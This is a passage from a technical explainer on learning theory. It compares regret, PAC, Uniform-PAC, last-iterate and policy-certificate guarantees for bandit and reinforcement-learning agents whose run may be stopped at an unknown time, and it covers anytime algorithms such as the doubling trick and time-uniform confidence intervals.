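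These bounds explain why learning is often much faster than the worst case suggests, but they don't tell an owner in advance how long a run must be. The variances and the differences between actions are unknown at the start, just like the mixing times, but they can be estimated during the run. A version of Bernstein's inequality uses the variance observed so far in place of the true one, so the agent can calculate its margin of error from its own data. The owner may therefore be able to tell how good the policy is when the run reaches step 10,000, even if they couldn't predict it beforehand.

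### Comparing methods instead of predicting run times

Bounds can guide the choice of a method even when they greatly overestimate the experience needed. For example, a step size of 1/n makes the learning time exponential in the effective horizon, while a small change to the schedule makes it polynomial. An engineer can choose the second schedule on this basis without knowing any constants, whereas the convergence theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

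In such comparisons, a smaller upper bound may only reflect a better proof. In 1998, the available bounds suggested that Q-learning and model-based learning were about equally fast, but Kearns and Singh had treated γ as fixed, which hid its effect. By 2020, the best bounds were proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁵ for Q-learning and 1/(1 − γ)³ for model-based learning. At γ = 0.99, these terms differ by a factor of 10,000, but the true worst-case factor is about 100, and the rest of the gap was due to the proofs. Q-learning was not known to be slower at all until Li and colleagues proved a lower bound for it.

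The comparison is between worst cases. The environment that slows Q-learning down was built for that purpose, so the theorem doesn't show that Q-learning will perform worse on a given task or at a given moment. Rates also describe only how the required experience grows as the horizon lengthens or the accuracy target gets stricter. They leave out constants, which can determine which method is ahead in a short run.

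## Criteria that count mistakes during learning

An owner can use a bound on sample complexity to work out how long a run must be, but the bound doesn't limit how badly the learner behaves before then. Other criteria cover the whole run, and they all start from the sequence of gaps Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃, …, one for each step. A step is a single use of a policy, such as a pull in a bandit or an episode in an episodic task. The sum of the gaps up to τ is the regret, or the reward lost by then, and the gap at τ shows how good the policy left in place is.

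### Twenty mistakes in a million steps

Suppose a learner plays the best policy at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it plays the worst one, which earns 1 less reward on average. After a million steps it has made 20 mistakes, at the powers of two from 2⁰ = 1 to 2¹⁹ = 524,288. Its regret is therefore 20, and each doubling of the run adds only 1 more. This is very low. In the hardest bandits, no learner can keep its regret below the order of √T, which is 1,000 for a million steps. Yet this learner never stops making mistakes, and if the run is cut short at step 524,288, the policy in use is the worst one.

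How much this matters depends on what stops the run. A power cut that is equally likely at each of the million steps has a 1 in 50,000 chance of coinciding with a mistake, but an overseer who ends the run when they see a bad action will always stop it at a mistake.

The owner can also randomly pick one of the policies used so far instead of relying on the latest. As in the first section, its expected gap is the average regret, which at step 524,288 is 20/524,288, or about 0.00004. This doesn't require knowing τ or storing every policy. The owner can keep one policy and, at each step t, replace it with the current one with probability 1/t. This works for any learner with low regret, but the result is only as good as the average policy so far, which may be poor early in a run.

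### What regret bounds leave open

Regret bounds come in several versions. A bound on expected regret limits the average regret over all possible runs. A high-probability bound limits the regret of a single run of length T, except with some small probability δ. A uniform high-probability bound holds for all T at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ the regret stays within the bound throughout the run.

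The uniform version is the most useful of the three when τ is unknown. A high-probability bound for a planned length also holds at earlier stops, since regret can only grow, but it is loose there. If the bound is 1,000 for a million steps, all of that regret may occur in the first 1,000 steps. Separate bounds for each T are not enough either, because each can hold with 95% probability even if every run breaks the bound at some T.

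Low expected regret does not rule out rare disasters. An expected regret of 50 after a million steps could mean a regret of 50 in every run, or a regret of one million in one run out of 20,000 and zero in the rest. A high-probability bound on regret can be low even when expected regret is high. Dann and colleagues show this with a learner that, with probability δ, plays the worst policy for the whole run and otherwise plays the best policy throughout. With δ = 0.05, its regret is zero in 95% of runs, but its expected regret after a million steps is 50,000.

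None of these bounds limits the gap at a particular step. Dann and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses drug treatments. A few severe complications can add as much regret as many minor side effects, and a program with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. The researchers prove that this can happen under any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly. The learner can make another mistake whenever the bound has grown enough to allow it. The powers-of-two learner's bound grows as the logarithm of T, which allows one mistake each time T doubles.

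### Counting mistakes at one level of accuracy

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound limits the number of mistakes rather than their total size. The user chooses an accuracy ε and an allowed failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps with a gap above ε stays below a stated limit, even if the run never ends. The powers-of-two learner has no such bound for any ε below 1, because it never stops making mistakes.

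Researchers also use "PAC" for a different guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) calls an algorithm PAC if it outputs a policy within ε of the best after a stated number of episodes, which is the kind of guarantee the previous section described. The mistake-counting version limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, so an algorithm allowed 10,000 mistakes could make one at any point in the run, including at τ.

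A PAC bound also does not require the learner to improve beyond ε, since a learner with a gap of ε/2 at every step makes no mistakes by this count. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms stay at such a gap because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. If the run then lasts 100 times longer than planned, the policy does not improve in the extra time.

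Choosing a small ε to avoid this can make the learner very slow to start. Dann and colleagues compared several algorithms on randomly generated environments with three actions and ten steps per episode, setting ε to 0.1 for the algorithms that need it. Three of the PAC algorithms collect a set amount of data before they change their policy. Even with only five states, they would not have changed it once in 10 million episodes. To get any learning, Dann and colleagues had to shorten the waiting periods by a factor of 1,000 for two of them and a million for the third, which gave up the algorithms' guarantees.

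### From PAC to regret, at one run length

A limit on the number of mistakes also limits the regret, but only weakly. Suppose a PAC learner may make 1/ε² mistakes, no gap is larger than 1, and the user has chosen ε = 0.01. In the worst case, the learner has a gap of 1 for 10,000 steps and a gap of 0.01 on every later step.

| Run length T | Worst-case regret | T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 464 |
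| 1 million | 19,900 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1,009,900 | 215,443 |

At a million steps, the regret is about twice T^(2/3). In a much shorter run, the learner has made only mistakes. In a much longer one, the small gap of 0.01 dominates, and regret grows in proportion to T. Dann and colleagues prove that this is typical. The best regret guarantee that a PAC bound of order 1/ε² implies is of order T^(2/3), and it holds only at a run length of order 1/ε³. Choosing ε to match the run length requires knowing T, so it can't be done when the stopping time τ is unknown. Even at the right length, the guarantee is far worse than the √T that good regret-minimising algorithms achieve, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

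### Giving up for good, or never

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T over an endless run, even if it only faces two-armed bandits.

The proof compares two bandits. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 in both, while arm 2 does so with probability 0.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second. In the first bandit, pulling arm 2 is a mistake with a gap of 0.05, so a learner with a PAC bound for some smaller ε will probably abandon arm 2 after at most some number N of pulls. The same results could also occur in the second bandit, where each result is at least 0.8 times as likely and the whole series is therefore at least 0.8^N times as likely. The learner therefore has some chance, however small, of abandoning arm 2 in the second bandit, where it is the better arm. It would then lose an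 expected 0.05 at every later step, and this possibility is enough to make its expected regret grow in proportion to T.

To keep expected regret low forever, a learner has to keep trying every arm occasionally. The asymptotically optimal agents likewise had to keep exploring, and they did so until they fell into traps.

The conflict matters only if the run has no maximum length, because any fixed failure probability δ will then eventually be too large. Suppose instead that the run lasts at most a million steps and no gap is larger than 1. A PAC learner with a δ of one in a million then adds at most 1 to its expected regret by failing. PAC bounds grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so making δ this small doesn't loosen them much. If the number of mistakes allowed is proportional to this logarithm, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million makes that number less than five times as large.

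### Counting mistakes at every level of accuracy

Dann and colleagues proposed Uniform-PAC to remove the dependence on a chosen ε. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps with a gap above ε stays below a limit for every ε simultaneously. This limit may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and log(1/δ). Because the learner doesn't receive ε as an input, it can't stop improving once it reaches a target accuracy.

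Suppose the limit is 1/ε² for every ε. At most 100 gaps in the entire run can then exceed 0.1, and at most 10,000 can exceed 0.01. In general, the kth largest gap can be no larger than 1/√k. The learner must converge, because only finitely many gaps exceed any given size. Its regret after T steps is at most

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T,

which is less than 2√T, or 2,000 for a million steps. The PAC learner in the table had the same limit on mistakes, but only at ε = 0.01, and could lose 19,900 in the same time. Steier writes this conversion as an integral over accuracy levels, which turns any Uniform-PAC bound into a regret bound.

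Dann and colleagues called Uniform-PAC the new "gold-standard" for theoretical guarantees. Existing algorithms didn't meet it, because those built for PAC bounds stopped learning and those built for low regret kept returning to every action. Their algorithm, UBEV, meets it by using confidence intervals based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which remain valid however much data arrives. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, UBEV has at most on the order of S × A × H⁴/ε² episodes with a gap above ε, for small ε and ignoring logarithmic factors.

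Later work removed the need for a separate estimate for every state. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) covers learners that describe states by a list of features, and *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) covers a wider class of models. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves a similar bound, of order d²H⁶/ε² with d features, for environments with deterministic transitions, but the bound counts only gaps larger than ε plus a fixed amount. Unless that amount is zero, smaller gaps may recur forever and the learner may not converge.

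Uniform-PAC also conflicts with expected regret, since it includes a PAC bound for every ε. A learner that satisfies it still has a small chance of settling on the wrong policy.

### A ceiling on every gap

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that a Uniform-PAC learner can still play a very bad policy late in a run. Suppose a learner makes only one mistake, with a gap of 1, at step 524,288. It meets a Uniform-PAC limit of 1/ε², and its regret never exceeds 1. But someone who stops it at that step gets the same policy as they would from the powers-of-two learner.

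Liu and colleagues propose a criterion that limits each gap separately. An algorithm has a uniform last-iterate guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ_t ≤ F(δ, t) at every step t,

where F is a power of 1/t multiplied by logarithmic factors. For each possible τ, this gives an upper bound on the gap that the owner can calculate before the run begins, which is what the first section asked for. The power has to be above zero for the guarantee to mean much, because a constant bound of 1 would admit the powers-of-two learner.

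If the gap is at most 1/√t at every step t, no gap exceeds ε after step 1/ε². The number of mistakes is at most 1/ε² for every ε, and the regret over T steps is below 2√T. A uniform last-iterate guarantee therefore implies Uniform-PAC and a uniform high-probability regret bound.

No algorithm can guarantee that the gap shrinks faster than 1/√t for all bandits. If the gap always stayed below t^(−0.6), for example, the regret would be at most about 2.5 × T^0.4, but in the hardest bandits regret must grow as √T. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for individual steps. In a family of bandits that differ in which arm is best, the chance of choosing a worse arm stays above a fixed level at every step until the learner has had enough time to tell the arms apart. An owner therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a particular step early in the run.

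### Why elimination works

Elimination algorithms achieve this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner keeps a list of arms that could still be the best and pulls them in turn. It calculates a margin of error for each arm's average and drops an arm for good when the top of its margin lies below the bottom of another arm's. With high probability, the learner never drops the best arm and drops every bad arm before the ceiling on the gap falls below that arm's gap.

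For two arms and 95% confidence, the formula of Liu and colleagues limits the gap to less than 0.041 at step 524,288 and less than 0.031 at step one million. During a burn-in of about 490 steps, the limit is above 1.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes that trying the most promising arm most of the time and a random one otherwise can't reach a rate of 1/√t, even in bandits. If the learner explores with probability p at each step, exploration adds about p to the gap. After t steps it has about t × p random pulls to learn from, which leaves an error of about 1/√(t × p). The two are equal when p = t^(−1/3), so after a million steps the gap is about 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Elimination does better because it explores only among arms that could still be good.

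### Why optimism fails

Optimistic algorithms choose the arm with the highest sum of average reward and exploration bonus. The best known is UCB (upper confidence bound). In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, an arm that has been pulled N times has a bonus of √(ln(2t²/δ)/N) in round t. The bonus shrinks when the learner pulls the arm and grows slowly otherwise. However bad an arm is, its bonus eventually becomes large enough for the learner to try it again. UCB therefore never stops making mistakes and can't have a last-iterate guarantee that shrinks to zero.

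Its mistakes resemble those of the powers-of-two learner. Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and the observed averages match these exactly. Late in the run, this learner returns to the worse arm each time the number of steps has grown by about 8%, while the powers-of-two learner returns each time the number has doubled.

The lil'UCB algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes because each arm's bonus depends only on how often the learner has pulled that arm. It also has a nearly optimal Uniform-PAC bound. But Liu and colleagues prove that its last mistake can come very late. In their example, each of two arms always gives the same reward, and the two rewards differ by d. Just before the worse arm's last pull, its bonus exceeds d by only about d². The learner makes that pull only once the better arm's bonus has fallen to about d², which takes on the order of 1/d⁴ pulls.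 With d = 0.1, this is about 10,000 pulls, leaving out logarithmic factors, although about 100 are enough to tell such arms apart. The gap at that moment is of order t^(−1/4), so lil'UCB doesn't achieve the 1/√t rate. A nearly optimal Uniform-PAC bound therefore doesn't imply a nearly optimal last-iterate guarantee.

### What a ceiling costs

Elimination explores more at the start, because it pulls a doubtful arm as often as a promising one. With average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 and 95% confidence, the learner pulls each arm about 196 times before it can drop the worse one, again assuming that the observed averages are exact. By then it has lost about 78 in reward. After the same 392 steps, UCB has pulled the worse arm only about 42 times and lost about 17. UCB's total loss doesn't reach 78 until about step 1.5 million.

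Liu and colleagues acknowledge this crossover and suggest that finding it would help people decide when to use elimination in high-stakes settings. If the run stops within the first 392 steps of this example, UCB is better on both counts, because elimination is still alternating between the arms and would be on the worse one half the time. After that, elimination always plays the better arm, while UCB still occasionally plays the worse one.

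Environments with several states require many more episodes and much more computation. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for episodic tasks that starts with a list of all policies that assign one action to each state at each step. In each phase it ignores the real rewards and explores wherever its model is most uncertain. It then uses the improved model to estimate the value of every remaining policy and drops the bad ones. The bound on the gap after t episodes is of order √(S³AH⁵/t), apart from logarithmic factors. With 10 states, four actions and 10 steps per episode, this expression takes about 4 million episodes to fall below 10, the largest gap possible. The initial list has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, so no computer could run the algorithm even on this small environment. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can have the same guarantee.

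If the best arm is unlucky early on, an elimination algorithm also drops it and never tries it again. A last-iterate guarantee that shrinks to zero implies Uniform-PAC, so the conflict with expected regret applies here too. *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) concludes more generally that such learners share the disadvantages of Uniform-PAC.

The required rate can also be harder to reach when the environment contains another learner. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and neither needs to know what the other is doing. The average of all the policies a player has used can approach the best possible policy at a rate of T^(−1/2), but the current policy can't be guaranteed to approach it faster than T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, after a million rounds the distance from the best policy is 0.001 for the average,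 while the best possible guarantee for the current policy is 0.03. This is because a player who plays well can make all the opponent's actions equally good, which leaves the opponent with nothing to learn from. The paper's method for making the current policy converge requires knowing T in advance.

### A small chance of a mistake at each step

Some owners don't need a guarantee that covers every step at once. Suppose the powers-of-two learner instead makes a mistake with probability 1/t at each step t. It still makes mistakes forever, and its expected regret after a million steps is about 14. But the chance of a mistake at step 524,288 is now only 1 in 524,288, so if a power cut ends the run at that step, the owner will almost certainly have the best policy.

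Zhan, Han and Zhang (2025), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, prove that an existing algorithm behaves this way. At each step it draws an arm at random, and an arm's probability falls with the square of how far its estimated total loss exceeds the lowest among the arms. Earlier work had shown that the algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically in bandits with fixed average rewards. Zhan and colleagues show that its expected gap at step t is also at most a constant divided by t, which they point out doesn't follow from low regret alone.

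For a fixed bandit, 1/t is faster than the 1/√t of the last-iterate guarantee. The two rates are consistent because the constant in the 1/t bound depends on the bandit and becomes very large when the arms are close together. It includes a factor of 1/Δ⁸, where Δ is the smallest difference between the average reward of the best arm and that of a worse one. Even for arms with averages of 0.9 and 0.5, the bound is not useful until about step 450,000, assuming the remaining unspecified constant is 1.

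This kind of guarantee is enough if the stop is independent of the learner's random choices. It doesn't protect against an overseer who ends the run after seeing a bad action, because the learner will keep taking bad actions. In that case, the owner needs a bound that holds at all steps simultaneously.

### Certificates

An owner who can't get a useful limit in advance may still get one during the run. Normally the learner can't tell how large its gaps are, because it observes the rewards it collects but not how much the best policy would have earned. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, propose that before each episode the learner should output a range for the expected total reward of its current policy and an upper bound on that policy's gap. A doctor could then take over if the bound for the next patient was too high.

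A learner could meet this demand by always reporting the largest possible gap, so the definition also requires the certificates to shrink. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate must be correct, and there must be a limit on either their sum over T episodes or, for every ε, the number that exceed ε. Limiting the number of large certificates is the stronger requirement, and it implies Uniform-PAC because the true gap is never larger than its certificate.

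The algorithm ORLC calculates certificates as follows:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from its data, with margins of error.
2. It calculates an optimistic value for each policy and picks the policy for which this is highest. The best policy's true value can't be higher than this figure.
3. It calculates a pessimistic value for the policy it picked, which that policy's true value can't be lower than.
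4. The difference between the two values is the certificate.

For example, if the optimistic value is 8.3 and the pessimistic value is 7.1, the gap is at most 1.2. The pessimistic values also help the learner explore. They show how uncertain its estimates of later rewards are, which allows smaller bonuses. ORLC was the first algorithm with a PAC bound whose main term, S × A × H²/ε², is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

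Certificates solve the problem of late mistakes when every episode has the same task. The owner can keep the policy with the smallest certificate so far and use it whenever the run ends. If at most 1,000 certificates can exceed 0.1, at least one of the first 1,001 must be 0.1 or lower, and from then on the owner has a policy with a gap of at most 0.1. If a powers-of-two learner had valid certificates, its certificate at step 524,288 would have to be at least 1, and its owner could go back to an earlier policy. Dann and colleagues describe algorithms with such certificates as "anytime interruptable".

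This fallback doesn't work if episodes differ, for example when each one is a new patient, because a policy with a good certificate for one patient may be bad for the next. For this setting, Dann and colleagues give an algorithm that limits only the sum of the certificates, so large ones may keep appearing, though less and less often. They tested it in a simulation with 10 states and 40 actions, in which the mix of situations changed suddenly halfway through 4 million episodes. The true gaps and the certificates both jumped, and their correlation was 0.94, so a person watching the certificates would have noticed the drop in performance.

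Certificates can take a long time to become informative. For 10 states, four actions, 10 steps per episode and 95% confidence, ORLC's formula keeps the certificate at 10, the largest possible gap, until some state-action pair has nearly 400,000 observations. Dann and colleagues also give a version with narrower margins and the same theoretical guarantee. Steier recommends collecting more data until a policy's certificate falls below the gap the user will accept, and using the policy only then. If the run ends before that, the user at least knows that the policy has no useful guarantee.

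### The criteria compared at an unknown stop

The table assumes that gaps are at most 1, that the last three criteria hold at their usual rates (1/ε² mistakes or a gap of 1/√t), and that the high-probability guarantees don't fail. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Criterion | Reward lost by τ | Policy in force at τ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, for all T | limited on average over runs, if τ doesn't depend on the run | no limit on its gap |
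| High-probability regret, for a planned T | at most the bound for the full run | no limit on its gap |
| High-probability regret, for all T | at most the bound for a run of length τ | no limit on its gap, but a random earlier policy is good on average |
| PAC, for a chosen ε | at most a fixed amount plus ε per step | gap above ε at a limited number of steps, which may include τ; no guarantee of improvement below ε |
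| Uniform-PAC | √τ | gap goes to zero in the limit, but may be large at any one τ |
| Uniform last-iterate guarantee | √τ | gap at most 1/√τ |
| Policy certificates, with a limit on how many are large | √τ | gap at most the current certificate; if all episodes pose the same task, the owner can use the policy with the best certificate so far |

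## Algorithms that do not need to know when they will be stopped

Some of the guarantees in the table above hold whenever the run ends, but only for an algorithm that does not need to know the run length T. Many algorithms take T as an input. To remove this requirement, their designers can either restart the algorithm on a schedule or replace each quantity that depends on T with one that depends only on what has happened so far.

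### Where the run length enters

The stopping time most often matters when choosing the step size. Suppose an agent estimates an arm's average reward with a constant step size α. After t updates, a fraction (1 − α)^t of its initial error remains. Randomness in the rewards also keeps the estimate fluctuating, which adds an error of about √(α/2) times the standard deviation of one reward. A larger step size therefore removes the initial error faster but leaves more random error.

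If the agent knows T, a step size of α = ln(T)/T is a sensible compromise, since it leaves only about 1/T of the initial error at the end. For a million updates, α is about 0.000014. But if someone stops that agent after 1,000 updates, it still has 98.6% of its initial error, whereas an agent that planned for 1,000 updates has removed 99.9% by then. If the second agent continues to a million updates, however, its random error is 22 times that of the agent that planned for a million.

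Exploration budgets cause the same problem. A simple bandit strategy alternates between two arms for a while and then commits to the one that did better. To keep the worst-case regret low over T steps, the number of exploratory pulls should grow as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants. If the run ends at step 5,000, the agent has pulled the worse arm half the time and never used what it learned.

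Confidence intervals also contain T when an algorithm relies on them at T different times. To keep the total failure probability within δ, the algorithm can allow each interval a failure probability of only δ/T, so ln T appears in the margin of error.

### Restarting with a doubled guess

An agent that doesn't know the run length T can guess it. In the doubling trick, the agent runs its algorithm with a planned length of 1 step, then restarts from scratch with a planned length of 2, then 4, then 8, and so on.

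Suppose the algorithm's regret is at most c√L when it knows the correct length L. If the agent has reached the run of length 2^m, its total regret is at most

c × (1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2^m)),

which is less than √2/(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.41 times c√(2^m). The earlier runs took 2^m − 1 steps, so T is at least 2^m and the regret is at most 3.41c√T. It doesn't matter that the last run is unfinished, because regret never falls, so counting that run in full can only overstate the total.

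After a million steps, the sum is about 2,470c, compared with 1,000c for an agent that knew the length. Other growth rates hardly help, since the best constant factor between one run's length and the next, about 2.62, only lowers 3.41 to 3.33.

The regret bound doesn't show how restarts affect the policy. Each restart discards everything the agent has learned, so at step 524,288 the agent knows no more than it did at step 1. The restarts come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the same steps at which the powers-of-two learner in the previous section made its mistakes. An owner who only wants a policy at the end can save the one from the last completed run, but this doesn't help a patient whose treatment the agent chooses at a restart.

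Restarting also works badly for algorithms whose regret is logarithmic. If the regret of a run of length L is at most c × ln L, the bounds for the separate runs add up to about 132c after a million steps, compared with 14c for a single run of known length. This total grows as the square of ln T, where T is the total number of steps. Besson and Kaufmann proved in 2018 that restarts at geometrically growing intervals cannot preserve logarithmic regret.

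They also studied schedules that grow much faster, such as run lengths of 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, where each is the square of the one before. The logarithms of the lengths double each time, so an algorithm whose regret in a run of length L is at most c ln L has a total regret of at most 4c ln T after T steps. But an algorithm with a bound of c√L may lose up to 65,536c in the sixth run, which has a planned length of 4.3 billion. If that run has only just begun, this is about c for every step so far, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Raising each length to the power 1.1 instead of squaring it is a compromise that turns a √T bound into one of order T^0.55 and multiplies a logarithmic bound by about 12.

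### When unfinished work is worth nothing

Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein studied a harsher version of this problem in the early 1990s. A contract algorithm needs a time budget in advance and may have no useful answer until that budget runs out. An interruptible algorithm can give an answer at any time. They made contract algorithms interruptible by running them repeatedly with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the answer from the latest finished run.

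The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. After 1,022 seconds, the 512-second run has one second to go, and the best finished answer comes from the 256-second run. A contract algorithm could have produced that answer in about a quarter of the time. If each budget is b times the previous one, the worst-case ratio of elapsed time to the length of the last finished run is b²/(b − 1), which is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for both b = 1.5 and b = 3. Zilberstein and others later proved that no schedule on a single processor can do better than 4.

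We can apply this construction to the fixed-budget algorithms that Kim and colleagues designed for finding a good policy. If only a quarter of the steps count, the effect depends on how quickly accuracy improves. An error that shrinks as 1/√n doubles. The effect is much larger if the chance of picking a bad policy is e^(−n/1000). After 10,000 steps, that chance is about 0.005% with a known budget, but about 8% if only a quarter of the steps count.

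### Why repeated checking breaks a confidence interval

Restarting leaves the algorithm itself unchanged, but we can often do better by modifying the part that depends on T, which is usually a confidence interval.

An ordinary 95% interval contains the true average with 95% probability at a single sample size fixed in advance. If someone checks it at ten equally spaced times, the chance that it misses at least once is about 19%. If the checks never end, a miss is certain. With checks after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 pulls, for example, 99% of the data are new at each later check, so each check has an almost independent 5% chance of a miss.

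This is most harmful when the data determine when the run stops. Suppose an owner compares two identical arms and ends the run as soon as the interval for their difference excludes zero. The interval will eventually exclude zero, and the owner will wrongly conclude that one arm is better. Bonnerjee and Ramdas (2026), in *A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms*, mention another common rule, which is to stop when successive updates barely change the result. A guarantee for a fixed number of updates doesn't justify either rule. With shrinking step sizes, an agent's estimates eventually stop moving whether or not they are right. The pump agent's estimate, for example, rose only from 10 to 10.00025 when the correct value was 30.

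The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far an average strays from the true mean over an endless run. Measured in standard deviations of the average, the deviation comes close to √(2 ln ln n) infinitely often, where n is the number of pulls, but it exceeds any fixed multiple of this greater than one only finitely often. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations each way will therefore eventually miss the true mean. The interval needs to widen only slightly, since √(2 ln ln n) is 1.97 for a thousand pulls and 2.46 for a billion.

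### Sharing out the risk

We can build an interval that is valid at all times by dividing the total failure probability δ among infinitely many moments, for example by allowing a failure probability proportional to δ/n² after n pulls. These probabilities have a finite sum because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges. The resulting margin of error is of order √(ln n / n).

Giving each pull its own share is wasteful, because the averages after 1,000 and 1,001 pulls are nearly the same. A stronger form of Hoeffding's inequality covers all the pulls between one power of two and the next, so each doubling needs only one share. After n pulls there have been only about log₂ n doublings, so the margin contains the logarithm of a logarithm. The table gives the margins for rewards between 0 and 1 with 95% confidence.

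| Pulls | Number of pulls fixed in advance | One share per pull | One share per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.129 | 0.092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0023 |

Both pull counts are just below a power of two. This favours the last column, because its margin jumps by about 40% at each power of two and then shrinks until the next.

UBEV, the algorithm with which Dann and colleagues first achieved Uniform-PAC, uses intervals of this kind. If the agent has tried an action n times in a given state and at a given step of the episode, the margin for its average reward is

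√((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n),

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. With 10 states, four actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the term ln(18SAH/δ) is 11.9. The term 2 ln ln n is only 3.9 after a thousand tries and 6.1 after a billion. Covering every state and action therefore widens the intervals more than covering every moment does.

Earlier algorithms such as UCB-VI used margins of order √(ln T / n), where T is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Like UCB's bonus, this margin keeps growing between tries. After 100 tries, it is about 0.26 at episode 1,000, 0.37 at episode one million and 0.53 at episode one trillion. UBEV's margin stays at 0.39 until the agent tries the action again, so UBEV can permanently stop trying bad actions.

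The change also mattered in practice. In simulations, one version of UCB-VI learned much more slowly than UBEV, though the two differed in little except how fast their margins shrink. Dann and colleagues, who ran the simulations, point out that simpler margins of order √(ln n / n) would also be enough for Uniform-PAC, but they knew of no reinforcement-learning algorithm that used them.

### Random step sizes without a planned length

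*Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (Wang, Xu and Chi, 2026) presents a version of Q-learning that explores without confidence intervals. It keeps several copies of each estimate and updates each copy with its own random step size, so the copies spread out. The agent acts on a mixture of the highest copies. An action it has rarely tried is likely to have at least one high copy, so the agent explores it without a bonus.

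The number of copies, J, depends on T. In the proof, each copy has about an 8% chance of being high enough to keep the agent exploring, so the chance that all J copies are too low is 0.92^J. This chance has to be tiny because the argument covers every state, action, step and episode. With 10 states, four actions, 10 steps per episode and δ = 0.05, the proof requires 201 copies for a thousand episodes and 285 for a million. The spread of the random step sizes also has to grow with ln T.

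The anytime variant divides the visits to each state-action pair into stages, each 1 + 1/H times as long as the last. At each visit, it sets the number of copies and their spread from the current stage's index and length. Stage q gets a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/(q + 1)², so the total stays finite however many stages there are. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret is still of order √(H⁵SAT), apart from logarithmic factors, so not knowing T leaves the main term of the bound unchanged.

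This method includes a mild form of restarting. At the end of each stage, the agent resets one set of copies to high values to keep exploring. It updates a second set at every visit and never resets it, so unlike an agent using the doubling trick, it doesn't forget everything at once.

In experiments on grid mazes and chains of states, the method had lower regret than Q-learning with bonuses and two earlier randomised versions. But Wang and colleagues used 20 copies in every experiment, so they didn't test the formulas that contain T or the stage length.

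### A certificate for Q-learning

The margins so far apply to averages of independent rewards. Q-learning estimates are harder to handle because each estimate's target depends on other estimates, which are also changing. Bonnerjee and Ramdas give a method that uses the data observed during a run to find bounds that hold at all times for many algorithms of this kind.

They first show how the error changes in one update. Their simplest reinforcement-learning example is temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy instead of looking for the best one. If Z_t is the squared distance between the agent's parameters and the correct ones, then

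Z_t ≤ (1 − 2κα_t) × Z_{t−1} + (size of the update)² + luck_t,

where α_t is the step size and κ measures how strongly an average update pulls the parameters towards the correct values. The agent can observe the size of the update. The luck term is unknown, but its average is zero.

The remaining problem is to limit the accumulated luck. One solution uses Ville's inequality. A gambler who starts with 1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, regardless of the strategy or the length of the game. Bonnerjee and Ramdas construct an imaginary gambler who would reach 20 if the accumulated luck became too large. There is at least a 95% chance that this never happens, so the luck stays within the limit throughout the run with at least that probability. The bound on the old error then helps to calculate the bound on the new one.

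The result for temporal-difference learning allows any step sizes that the agent chooses before seeing the next sample. But it requires a known lower bound on κ and samples drawn independently from the states that the policy visits in the long run. In real experience, each state depends on the one before it, so the samples are not independent.

For Q-learning, the method lets the agent calculate an error bound ε_t at every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate in the table is within ε_t of its true value throughout the run. The agent can therefore stop once the action with the highest estimate in every state leads all others by more than 2ε_t. The policy that picks those actions is then optimal, because the errors are too small to change which action is best.

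In the pump example, repairing a worn pump is worth 30 and running it for one more day is worth 28. Suppose the estimates are 29.8 and 27.9 and ε_t is 0.9. The convergence theorem gave the owner no way to tell when the policy was exactly right, but here the lead of 1.9 is more than 2ε_t = 1.8, so the owner knows that it is and can stop.

The certificate depends on the step sizes. With a constant step size of 0.1, ε_t can't settle below about 1.7 in this example, because the bound includes the squared size of each update and the random wear of the pump keeps the updates large. For a lead of 2 to be enough for a certificate, the step size would have to fall below about 0.03, and lower still once we include the allowance for luck. Like the policy certificates in the previous section, the bound takes time to become useful, because it starts at the largest possible error, which is 50 if all estimates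 start at zero.

The gambler's betting strategy affects how tight the bound is. For a version of stochastic gradient descent that averages its results, Bonnerjee and Ramdas prove that one standard strategy gives a bound on the squared error of order ln t / t, while better strategies give ln ln t / t. At a million steps, ln t is about 14 and ln ln t is about 2.6.

### What an unknown end costs

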